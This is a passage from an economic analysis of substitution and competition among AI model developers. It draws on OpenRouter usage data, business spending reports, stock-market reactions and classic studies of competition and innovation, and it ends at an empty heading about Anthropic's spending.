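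Suppose Anthropic has 1,000 customers who each pay 10 and cost 4 to serve. It raises its price by 5%, to 10.50, and loses 100 of them. Sixty go to OpenAI, 15 go to Google, 15 go to open-weight models and 10 stop using AI. The diversion ratio from Anthropic to OpenAI is the share of the lost customers that OpenAI gains:

diversion ratio = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%.

Cross-price elasticity measures the same event differently, because it depends on how many customers OpenAI already had. If OpenAI had 10,000 customers, gaining 60 is a 0.6% increase, and the elasticity is 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12. If it had 500, the increase is 12% and the elasticity is 2.4. Anthropic's customers are equally willing to switch in both cases, so a low elasticity may only mean that the rival is big.

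Competition authorities also ask whether an imaginary sole seller of several products could profitably raise the price of at least one of them by a small amount, typically 5%. If it could, competition between those products was probably keeping the price down.

The price rise would cut Anthropic's profit by 150, from 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 to 900 × 6.50 = 5,850. But a company that owned Claude, GPT and Gemini would keep the 75 customers who moved to GPT or Gemini. If each still brought in a margin of 6, they would add 450, leaving the company with a net gain of 300. The table compares this with a case where few of the customers who leave Claude want GPT or Gemini.

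| | Close rivals | Separate niches |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customers who go to GPT or Gemini | 75 | 10 |
| Lost customers who go to open-weight models or stop using AI | 25 | 90 |
| Change in the sole owner's profit | +300 | −90 |

If the models serve separate niches, a single company that owned them all would have no reason to raise the price, so GPT and Gemini can't have been doing much to hold it down.

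The test can mislead when prices are already high. A monopolist raises its price until customers start leaving for poor alternatives, and at that price those alternatives look like close substitutes. Some of Claude's customers might consider an open-weight model only because Claude is expensive.

### Why prices reveal little so far

All these measures require price changes, and developers of closed models seldom change their prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8% of weeks. They studied business use of models through OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly startups and app developers, and through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, whose customers include more established companies. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Andrey Fradkin also works at Amazon.

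Their best estimate of how buyers respond to price is for open-weight models, which several hosting companies offer at different prices. When a host raised its price for a model by 1%, use of that model through the host fell by about 1.1%. This elasticity measures competition between companies such as Together AI and Groq that run the same model, not how many Claude customers would switch to GPT if Claude's price rose. OpenRouter also picks the host automatically for some requests, partly by price, so some of the response comes from its software and not from buyers.

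*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, attempted the harder comparison between different models. Because individual models' prices rarely changed, Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups, whose average prices did change. If one group's price rose by 10%, sales of another group rose by about 1.3% on average when both groups were open-weight or both were closed, and by less than 0.1% when one was open-weight and the other closed.

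Lisk's result suggests that closed models compete mainly with other closed models. But Lisk divided models only into open-weight and closed, so the estimates can't show whether Claude competes more closely with GPT than with Gemini. A group's average price also falls when users switch to a cheaper model within the group, even if no developer has cut a price.

Lisk's estimate of price sensitivity gives another reason to distrust the size of these effects. It implies that a seller raising its price by 10% would lose less than 8% of its sales, so almost every seller could earn more by charging more. Developers may be keeping prices low to win customers early, as Lisk suggests, or the estimate may be too low. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* obtains a similar figure from the same marketplace and warns that expensive models may have advantages that the data don't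 record, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

Buyers react much more strongly to quality than to price. In the same study, a model whose capability is one standard deviation higher has about 15 times the share of usage, all else equal. A customer who wouldn't switch to a rival for a 10% price cut may still switch for a better model. Measures of substitution that rely on prices can therefore miss competition on quality, which matters most for research.

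### Different leaders for different uses

In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a newer version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It uses the OpenRouter data and confirms that no single model leads in every use.

According to the 2025 version, OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into 12 uses, and Google's models led in just over half of them late in 2025. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August. In programming, health and marketing, usage was about as concentrated as it would be if two or three developers had equal shares. Usage across the whole platform was considerably less concentrated, as would be expected if developers specialised.

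Some of the difference between uses comes from how much quality buyers need. Programmers chose models with an average score of 0.51 on a common index of test results, while people translating text chose models averaging 0.32. Customers doing search engine optimisation paid $1.40 for a million tokens of input, compared with $0.17 for translators. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, similarly describes businesses that pay high prices for critical tasks and hobbyists who favour cheap models. A developer of frontier models and a developer of cheap ones may therefore share few buyers, as in Shaked and Sutton's model, even if neither specialises in a field.

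The leaders changed too often for these positions to look secure. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 50% early in 2025, Google reached just over 40% by mid-year, and xAI then took share from both. None of the ten most used models in December existed in February. Usage spread across still more developers in 2026, as the figures from Raman, Fang and Chen showed.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers in general switch models. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, and many chose the service for that reason. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. Large companies with negotiated contracts mostly don't use it.

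### Cheap models that many buyers avoid

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with equal test scores, according to the newer version of Demirer and colleagues' study. Many buyers still pay for the closed models, so they probably don't see models with equal scores as equal products.

Yet open-weight models had only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. The 2025 paper describes their share as staying below 30%, but its weekly data show it rising to 45% in August and falling back to 25% in December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that so many buyers may have paid more because test scores miss abilities that matter in practice, or because buyers distrust open-weight models due to weaker brands, privacy concerns or less customer support. A bank may also want a supplier it can hold liable if something goes wrong, which it doesn't get by downloading a model.

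That picture changed in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, tracks the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All usage (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
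| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share of usage fell by almost two-thirds in six months, although some of the remaining usage went to closed models from other developers. Lisk's data stop in February 2026, before most of this shift, so the estimates of weak substitution between open-weight and closed models may no longer hold.

But the four companies' own usage nearly tripled over the same six months. Much of the growth elsewhere may have come from work that nobody would have paid a frontier developer to do. Token shares also understate expensive models' share of spending. *The AI inference market isn't choosing a winner*, an April 2026 snapshot on the benchmark site CodeSOTA, estimated that models costing at least $5 per million tokens handled 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but received 72% of the spending.

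### Who loses customers to a new Claude model

Usage data from Anthropic's model releases suggest that Claude has a niche of its own. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily usage on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several releases. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. A few months later, Claude 4 Sonnet took usage mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

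Other developers' releases followed a different pattern. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total usage without taking much from any other model. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share of usage within a week, yet usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading coding model, stayed on its previous trend. Some coding apps offered Grok for free, so it may have attracted work that people would not have paid to do with Claude.

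Demirer and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's models differ horizontally (in kind) from other developers' models and vertically (in quality) from each other. This is reasonable, but the Sonnet releases are weaker evidence of a separate niche than they appear.

One reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received more than 80% of the money spent on OpenRouter early in 2025, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A new model that drew revenue from every other model in proportion to its share of spending would also have taken most of that revenue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of tokens was closer to half, so its market share explains only part of the pattern.

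The 20-day window is also short. The same study estimates that only about a third of buyers' eventual response to a change in the available models happens within three weeks. Moving from one Claude model to the next takes less testing than moving from GPT to Claude, so a short window captures a larger share of upgrades than of customers won from rivals.

The study finds nearly the reverse of the Sonnet pattern over a full year. It follows 28 frontier models that were still on sale a year after release. Their share of tokens typically fell by 91%. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely one assumes a developer's models substitute for each other.

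But a model can lose share without losing customers. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same period, and the revenue of a typical model in the group fell by only 8%, so rivals could have taken most of the share by attracting newcomers. However, the study found that within 277 applications, older models lost share almost as fast as on the whole platform. The decline therefore didn't come mainly from new applications replacing old ones, although a growing application could still have kept its old work on Claude and given new work to a rival.

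Neither method shows what Anthropic's customers would have done if it had released nothing, which is what matters most for its incentive to innovate. When a customer upgrades from one Claude model to another, the new model may have kept them from leaving for OpenAI. The usage data would record such a case as Claude taking demand from itself, even though Anthropic released the new model because of competition.

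### Why most firms rely on one model

About a quarter of Azure's business customers used more than one model in mid-2023, and about half did by mid-2025. In June 2025, most customers using several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues infer that these firms were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among specialised models.

The Azure figures are weak evidence of how buyers choose between developers. Azure did not sell Anthropic's models at the time, so a firm that used GPT through Azure and Claude through Amazon's cloud would count as using only one model. Most of Azure's widely used models came from OpenAI, and a firm would count as using several models even if it put 90% of its usage on GPT-4o and 10% on an older GPT model.

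OpenRouter's customers are more likely to use models from several developers. Borri and colleagues report that seven in ten accounts used at least two providers. But their data cover more than two years, so that share includes customers who switched from one developer to another as well as those who used both at once. *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study by Fradkin from April 2025, found that many individual apps used several models at the same time.

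If firms used models as specialists, their programmers might choose Claude and their marketing staff Gemini, so neither model would get 90% of the work. The Azure figures suggest that few firms split their work this way. However, a firm with only one kind of work would put nearly all its usage on one model even if every model were a specialist.

Heavy reliance on one model doesn't show that buyers see the others as poor substitutes. A buyer that considers two models interchangeable has no reason to use both, so it can give all its work to the cheaper one and switch if the other becomes cheaper. The two developers could compete fiercely for that buyer even though one of them sells it nothing.

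Switching costs could also keep a firm with one model, because it has to test a new model on its own work and adjust its software before moving. A large buyer can recover that cost within weeks, but a small one may never do so. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that coding agents, which include some of the largest buyers, replace their models quickly, while apps for role-play and creative writing do so slowly. Differences in switching costs could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that programming rewards capability more than most uses do.

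Habit is harder to identify, because it keeps customers in place even when switching would take no money or effort. *Demand for LLMs* found that usage of a new model rises quickly and then levels off within weeks. Customers who don't switch may prefer their old model, or they may not have looked at the new one. Comparing new customers with similar existing ones would help distinguish these explanations. If the new customers chose the latest model while the existing ones stayed with an older one, preference alone couldn't explain the difference.

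### Competition for business customers in 2026

Anthropic's most likely secure niche would be coding. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 54% of what large companies spent on models for coding, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits from estimates that make Anthropic look strong.

Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software, reported in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 34.4% of the businesses it tracks paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic led for the first time, and OpenAI's figure fell that month. Ramp also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. If the two companies had served separate niches, Anthropic would have had to find most of its customers among businesses with no supplier.

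The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that these figures count how many businesses pay each company, not how much they spend, and that most of the businesses are American.

Many customers bought from both companies. According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report*, 52% of businesses that paid for either also paid for the other. *Anthropic's breakout month*, an earlier analysis by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, put the businesses paying for both at 16% of all those tracked, up from 8% a year before. Engineers might prefer one model and sales staff another, in which case the overlap should last and the companies could share a business without much rivalry. Or businesses might be trying a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap should shrink and the companies would have to compete for each business.

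Prices fell during the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a series of cuts within about a month, and the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Sellers of close substitutes would probably match each other's cuts like this. But falling costs could also have led both companies to cut prices, and the average would fall without any cuts if businesses moved to cheaper models.

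Negotiations over discounts are better evidence of rivalry, because a customer can win a discount only if it has an alternative. Suppose a company values Claude at 10 and could get Codex at a price that leaves it 3 better off. Anthropic can then charge at most 7. If OpenAI offers a discount of 1, the company would be 4 better off with Codex, so Anthropic can charge at most 6. OpenAI's offer would reduce what Anthropic earns even if the company never used Codex. When Anthropic took a hard line on discounts, OpenAI offered more flexible terms, evidently because it thought some customers might switch.

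### How investors reacted to new rivals

Share prices offer another measure of substitution. If investors expect a new model to take customers from a company, that company's shares should fall when the model is released. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares two releases.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1-preview. Between 24 and 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17% and Alphabet's fell by 4%, while Meta's rose by 2%. Investors seem to have worried more about AI needing fewer chips than about DeepSeek taking customers from American developers.

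In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier. It was much less of a bargain. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. This time Nvidia's shares fell by less than 5%. Moonshot's Chinese competitors lost the most, with Zhipu's shares falling by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%. Contracts that track the expected share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2% respectively.

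On this evidence, investors saw Kimi K3 as a closer substitute for other Chinese models than for Claude or GPT. That agrees with Lisk's finding that models compete mainly with others of the same kind. But Zhipu and MiniMax also depend almost entirely on selling models, so losing the same number of customers would hurt them more than it would hurt a diversified company. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop open-weight models alongside much larger businesses, lost only about 1%.

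The share prices don't show the effect of either release on its own, because companies were reporting earnings in both periods and, in July 2026, investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders may be able to move the price.

Investors may also have doubted how many customers Moonshot could serve. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Some customers of other developers may have been willing to switch to Kimi K3 but unable to, which would make it look like a weaker substitute than it was.

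## What other industries show about competition and innovation

Sales data can show how readily buyers switch between AI models, but not how much research developers would do if buyers switched less, because nobody has yet observed the AI industry under both conditions. Economists have used the longer records of older industries to study whether stronger competition leads firms to innovate more.

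### An inverted U in British industry

In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) followed 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange from 1973 to 1994. They grouped the companies into 17 industries and counted the average number of American patents per company in each industry, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited.

They measured competition by profit margins. A company's margin is its operating profit, less the cost of its capital, divided by its sales. An industry's competition score, c, is 1 minus the average margin, so a score of 1 means prices only just cover costs. Market shares would have been a worse measure, because many British companies sold mainly abroad and faced rivals missing from British sales figures.

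The researchers then fitted a curve, allowing for permanent differences between industries and for events that affected all industries in a given year:

log of expected patents = 387.46c − 204.55c² + industry and year effects.

This curve rises and then falls, peaking at c = 387.46 ÷ (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which is a margin of 5.3%. On this curve, an industry with a margin of 10% would get 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and one with a margin of 1% would get 31% fewer. The typical industry was close to the peak, so there were many observations on both sides.

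Aghion, Bloom and colleagues explained the shape with a version of the step-by-step model, in which competition encourages firms to innovate when they are level with their rivals and discourages them when they are behind. The model also predicts that productivity gaps between firms should be wider in more competitive industries, and that the curve should be steeper where firms are closely matched. The British data supported both predictions.

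Innovation can also affect competition. A company that invents something valuable can raise its margin, which makes its industry look less competitive. To account for this, the researchers used policy changes that had little to do with any industry's research. The British government privatised steel in 1987, the competition authority intervened in brewing in 1986 and in razor blades in 1990, and the European single market exposed some industries to more foreign competition than others. The researchers estimated how far these changes, together with data on the same industries in France and the United States, explained each industry's competition score. When they controlled for the unexplained part, the two numbers in the formula hardly changed, to 385.13 and −204.83.

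Margins are still a doubtful measure of competition. Operating profit is usually calculated after subtracting research spending, so a company that raises its research budget will appear to face more competition. OpenAI's large losses would put it beyond the measure's level for perfect competition. When the researchers replaced patents with R&D spending, they found the same shape, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. British companies did not have to report their R&D before 1990, so the sample was much smaller.

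### Later tests of the curve

In *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, Hashmi (2013) repeated the test on American manufacturers and did not find an inverted U. Across the whole range of competition, more competitive industries obtained slightly fewer patents. Hashmi used exchange rates to separate cause from effect, because a rising dollar makes imports cheaper and so increases the competition American manufacturers face, whatever their own research has produced.

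Hashmi suggests that the two countries differ because firms in British industries were more closely matched, so competition was more likely to spur them than discourage them. But an earlier version of the work, a 2011 working paper covering 7,789 American companies in 116 industries, found the opposite, that competition increased patenting. It used measures of foreign competition in place of the exchange rates, and it explained the result by assuming that American firms were more closely matched than British ones. Because the finding changes sign with the method used to isolate competition, it is weak evidence for either side.

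The working paper also gives a reason not to look for one ideal margin. The average margin was 24% in its American data and 5% in its British data. Taken literally, the British curve implies that an industry with a 24% margin would obtain less than a thousandth as many patents as one at the peak. But the American industries averaged 5.5 citation-weighted patents per firm, not far below the British figure of 6.7.

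The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship"* (2025). The original formula can only rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so it could show a decline where innovation only levels off. Gelman used a more flexible curve and still found a rise followed by a fall, with a probability above 99%. However, both analyses assume that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and Gelman warns that the result is sensitive to this assumption. Both also compare patents with margins in the same year, although research can take years to produce a patent.

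Studies of foreign competition have more often found that it helps innovation. Hashmi's working paper cites a study of half a million European companies, which found that competition from Chinese imports raised R&D and patenting. It also cites a survey of more than 11,500 companies in 27 emerging markets, which found that pressure from foreign competitors stimulated innovation.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz, 2018) reports laboratory experiments that avoided the problem of reverse causation by setting how much competition each firm faced. Participants played the part of firms and paid for a chance to move one technological step ahead. The experimenters varied competition by changing how much two firms at the same technological level could earn. Stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more and firms that were behind to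 invest less, especially when the game was likely to end soon. This supports the mechanism behind the inverted U, but the experimenters chose the profits, so the result can't show which real industries have similar ones.

### Intel with and without AMD

A study of one industry can measure innovation more directly. Intel and its smaller rival AMD made about 95% of sales of personal computer processors, and standard speed tests show how good each chip was. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) asked what Intel would have done if AMD had never existed.

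Goettler and Gordon used quarterly data on prices, speeds, sales, production costs and R&D from 1993 to 2004. In their model, each company chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. Successful research makes its chip 20% better. Buyers decide whether to upgrade their computers, knowing that better and cheaper chips are on the way. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's main parameters so that it reproduced 15 features of the real market, such as average prices and how often each company improved its chips. They then simulated the industry thousands of times with different competitors.

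| Who sells the chips | Quarters in which the best chip improves | Average price | Industry R&D per quarter | Total benefit to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 60% | $194 | $0.83 billion | $2.98 trillion |
| Intel and an identical rival | 50% | $147 | $0.65 billion | $3.01 trillion |
| Intel alone | 62% | $297 | $1.67 billion | $2.86 trillion |
| A planner maximising the benefit to everyone | 87% | $44 | $6.67 billion | $4.03 trillion |

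Intel alone would have innovated 4.2% faster, with chips becoming about 58% faster each year instead of 55%. Consumers would still have lost about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have cost them more than the extra speed was worth. Innovation would also have increased far less than research spending. Intel alone would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies together, mostly on making success slightly more likely.

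Intel would have innovated faster without a competitor because chips are durable. Four-fifths of computer purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine, so a monopolist would have had to compete with the chips it had already sold. It could also have charged more for each upgrade. This is an exception to Arrow's argument that a secure monopolist gains little by replacing its own product, because owners of old chips pay the monopolist nothing more until they upgrade.

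The result depends on several features of the market. The two competitors would have innovated faster than a monopolist if buyers had cared much more about quality and less about price, or if new customers had arrived fast enough for a monopolist to rely on them instead of on upgrades. Competition helped most when AMD could learn from Intel, but not too easily. With 40% of the estimated advantage from copying, two identical companies would have innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. With no such advantage, one company would eventually have fallen too far behind to continue, and the other would have slowed down.

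Goettler and Gordon also examined AMD's complaint that Intel had shut it out of part of the market, which Intel settled in 2009 for $1.25 billion. In their simulations, innovation was fastest, at 4.8% above its usual rate, when AMD could not sell to half of all buyers. Consumers gained most when AMD could not sell to 40% of them, but the gain was small. Weakening competition somewhat could therefore help buyers if it sped up innovation enough.

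The study's main weakness is that Intel was never a monopolist during the period. The estimate comes from the behaviour of two competitors and a model of what a monopolist would do, and a statistical test rejects the model as an exact description of the data. The model also assumes that each company sells only one product and that no new companies enter the market.

### Making products closer substitutes

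*Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly* (Goettler and Gordon, 2014) comes closest to the question of specialisation. It simulates how research changes when buyers switch between products more or less readily. In its model, products don't last, companies can enter and leave the market, and each company tries to improve its product's quality step by step.

Buyers care about quality and price but also have personal tastes, and the more those tastes vary, the less closely the products substitute for each other. Suppose two companies charge the same price and the leader is k steps ahead. With the strength of preference for quality that Goettler and Gordon assumed, the leader's share of sales is

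share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5ks)),

where s measures how closely the products substitute for each other. The table applies this formula to three values of s from the range they studied.

| Substitutability (s) | Leader's share when 3 steps ahead | Share a follower gains by moving from 4 steps behind to 3 | Share a follower gains by drawing level from 1 step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 61% | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
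| 0.78 | 76% | 6.3 points | 9.6 points |
| 1.90 | 95% | 3.3 points | 22.1 points |

As products become closer substitutes, each improvement is at first worth more, because a better product takes more customers from its rivals. When substitution is at its closest, nearly all the reward goes to the firms at the top. A follower one step behind then gains a lot by catching up, but one four steps behind gains little from its next success.

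In the full simulations, innovation also rises and then falls as products become closer substitutes. At first, the leader and its nearest followers all do more research to win customers. Once products are similar enough, the leader defends its valuable position so strongly that a distant follower has little chance of catching it. Few customers are left for the runner-up, so the follower stops investing and eventually leaves the market. The leader then has less to defend against and cuts its own research.

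As products become closer substitutes, the leader becomes more willing to fight challengers but faces serious ones less often. At the low end of the range, with little copying, the simulated market nearly always has six or more companies. In the middle, it has three or four about three-quarters of the time, and at the high end it has only one 62% of the time. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of competition, because very strong competition can leave few companies in the market.

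The size of the decline depends on how easily new companies can enter. If one in ten could enter with a product as good as the leader's, the leader would never be safe for long, and innovation would fall only slightly when products were very close substitutes. If nobody could enter, innovation would fall steadily as products became closer substitutes, because no newcomer would replace a follower that had given up.

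By comparison, simply making entry cheaper changes the pace of innovation only a little in the simulations, because new companies mostly compete with followers for the leader's leftover customers. Goettler and Gordon compare this with Teshima's study of Mexican factories, in which tariff cuts increased research on lowering costs but did not affect research on new products.

For AI, the rising side of the curve supports the view that specialisation would slow innovation, and the falling side supports the opposite view. Frontier developers don't yet look like companies at the far end of the curve. The lead has changed hands several times, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's success in coding by pursuing coding too. Specialisation would therefore be more likely to reduce research than to encourage it among followers who have lost hope of catching up, though this judgement relies on one economic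 model.

The model is also an incomplete description of specialisation, because its companies can't choose to become more different from one another. A developer that specialises in law may become better at legal work, which could make its research more valuable even if it had fewer rivals. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's parameters instead of estimating them from an industry, so the model can't show where AI falls on the curve. They tried thousands of variations, and the inverted U usually remained unless newcomers could start at the frontier.

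### Rivals in research with different customers

Developers that specialise can serve different customers while still using similar technology. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured how similar American companies' technology was by the fields in which the companies held patents, and how much their markets overlapped by the industries in which they sold.

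This let them distinguish two effects of another company's research. If the companies used similar technology, the research tended to make both more productive, because knowledge spread between them. If they sold in the same markets, one company's research tended to reduce the other's value. Overall, the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed the losses from rivalry. In AI, however, patents would be a poor guide to how similar companies' technology is, because they cover so little of what developers know.

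If AI developers served separate niches but still used similar pre-training methods, an advance by one could help the others without taking any of their customers. Society would benefit from the shared knowledge, but developers might have less reason to fund such advances.

Goettler and Gordon's 2014 simulations represent copying by making research more productive for followers than for the leader. In these simulations, when products are close substitutes, some copying speeds up innovation because followers stay near enough to threaten the leader. When products are very different, copying only slows innovation, because the leader gains few customers by improving its product and soon loses its advantage. If copying is easy enough, the leader stops investing altogether.

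Specialised products and easy copying are therefore a bad combination for research. If Sutskever is right about accumulated learning, the two would seldom occur together, though advances in pre-training could still spread to every developer.

### Mergers among hard disk makers

The hard disk industry consolidated from about a dozen companies to three between 1996 and 2016. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) estimated a model of this consolidation in which companies choose whether to innovate, merge or leave, and used it to simulate different merger policies.

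Igami and Uetake found that more competitors encourage innovation up to a point, after which innovation roughly levels off rather than falling, as it would in an inverted U. The relationship also varied over time and with how productive a company was. They concluded that blocking mergers once three or fewer companies remain came close to the best balance.

That number depends on the details of their model. In their 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake recommended stopping mergers when five or fewer companies remained. Their simulations are therefore stronger evidence for caution about mergers in a concentrated industry than for any exact limit.

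A ban on mergers can also discourage research. In a presentation of the work, Igami (2019) explained that companies may enter an industry or invest in research partly because a competitor might later buy them. A strict policy would preserve competition among existing companies but could reduce the number of new companies that try to enter.

*Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) used four measures to study how innovation changed when the hard disk drive industry shrank from five companies to three. It used R&D spending and patents as signs of effort, and new products and the cost of storage to users as signs of results. Both kinds of measure were needed because a merged company could spend more on research and achieve less. A similar study of AI developers would need to compare their research budgets with how much better and cheaper their models became.

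### What carries over to frontier AI

The Intel result applies poorly to AI because most AI developers sell a service instead of a lasting product. Someone who owns an old chip can keep using it for free, but a customer of a closed model pays for every request. The developer can also withdraw the old model. An AI monopolist would therefore have less need to improve its model to persuade existing customers to buy again.

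The change from durable goods to services weakens the explanation for Intel's result, but it doesn't prove that competition would speed up AI research. When Goettler and Gordon simulated chips that wore out quickly, innovation fell faster with two companies than with one, because buyers had less time to benefit from a better chip. Customers who pay for an AI model by use can also switch before they have benefited from it for long.

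Open-weight models are more like chips, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it. They could put some pressure on a developer without close rivals to offer enough improvement to justify its price. But users can also download newer open-weight models from other developers, so the competition comes from current rivals as well as old products.

The growth of the AI market more clearly suggests that competition drives innovation. In the model of the chip industry, new customers made up 2.6% of the market each quarter, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues have been growing far faster than that. Some of that growth came from existing customers using AI more, but developers still depend much less than Intel did on persuading the same people to replace an old product.

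AI buyers, at least on OpenRouter, also respond much more to quality than to price. Goettler and Gordon found that two chip companies would innovate faster than one under those conditions.

How easily rivals can copy each other is harder to compare. Intel and AMD licensed technology to each other, which helped keep them close competitors. Frontier developers guard their models, but their general methods still spread. It is unclear whether followers can copy just enough to stay close, or so much that leading is no longer worth the cost.

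The number of leading AI companies is similar to the number of hard disk makers that remained in 2016. Igami and Uetake's results suggest that losing one of three strong competitors could matter more than losing one of ten. But three AI developers in separate niches might not put as much pressure on each other as three companies selling similar disks. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, newcomers that start at the frontier also keep pressure on the leader, and xAI's rapid rise made it resemble them.

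None of these studies covers an industry in which the product does much of the research on its successor. In the 2014 model, a company that spends x on research succeeds with probability

chance of success = ax ÷ (1 + ax),

where a measures how productive its research is. At the leader's usual productivity of 0.5, spending 2 gives it a 50% chance of success. A follower that can learn from the leader has a productivity of 0.6 in one version, so the same spending gives it about a 55% chance. Copying helps the follower to catch up.

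AI could reverse this advantage. If the leader's model raised its research productivity by half, to 0.75, spending 2 would give the leader a 60% chance of success. The leader would then tend to move further ahead even if both companies spent the same amount, and the follower might give up sooner. If the leader sold the model to everyone, the follower could use it for research too. The size of the lead would therefore depend partly on whether developers kept their best research models to themselves.

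## How AI developers invest when ahead and when pressed

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus gave outsiders their first largely audited view of a leading AI developer's finances, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. An amendment in November added figures for a quarter in which OpenAI was catching up.

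### How a company can lose money on profitable models

Amodei told Patel that a developer can lose money even if each of its models makes a profit. In his invented example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes a lifetime profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

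The loss depends on how fast training costs grow. Suppose each model earns four times what it cost to train, and costs as much to serve as to train. If the current model cost T and the next will cost g times as much, then

profit for the year = 4T − T − gT = (3 − g) × T.

If training costs rise tenfold, as in Amodei's example, the company loses 7. If they rise threefold, which is about the rate he gave for the whole industry's computing power, it breaks even. If they stop rising, it makes 2 a year. Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually because they can't grow faster than the economy forever.

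The company could also end its losses immediately by cancelling the next model, which would leave it with a profit of 3 for the year. Patel guessed that such profits would last about two months before customers found better models elsewhere. A developer with a secure lead could keep making them for much longer.

Amodei's other example shows why a year's profit is a poor guide to how much a developer invests. In it, a developer orders $100 billion of computing power in advance and plans to use half of it for research. Every $50 billion used to serve customers brings in $150 billion. The middle row below is Amodei's case, and the other two rows apply the same ratio.

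| Computing power that customers use | Revenue | Computing power left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Once the developer has ordered its computing power, profit falls as research increases. A large profit may just mean that customers used computing power meant for research.

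Rivalry can push research budgets up, but only as far as a developer is willing to bet on future sales. Patel asked why a developer wouldn't spend much more than half on research if progress is so valuable. Amodei replied that the returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of research brings roughly the same improvement. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion would bring only about 15% of the improvement from a tenfold increase. Patel thought the extra spending would still be worthwhile if a competitor was doing it. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said that a developer that bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and then earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt.

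### What Anthropic spent

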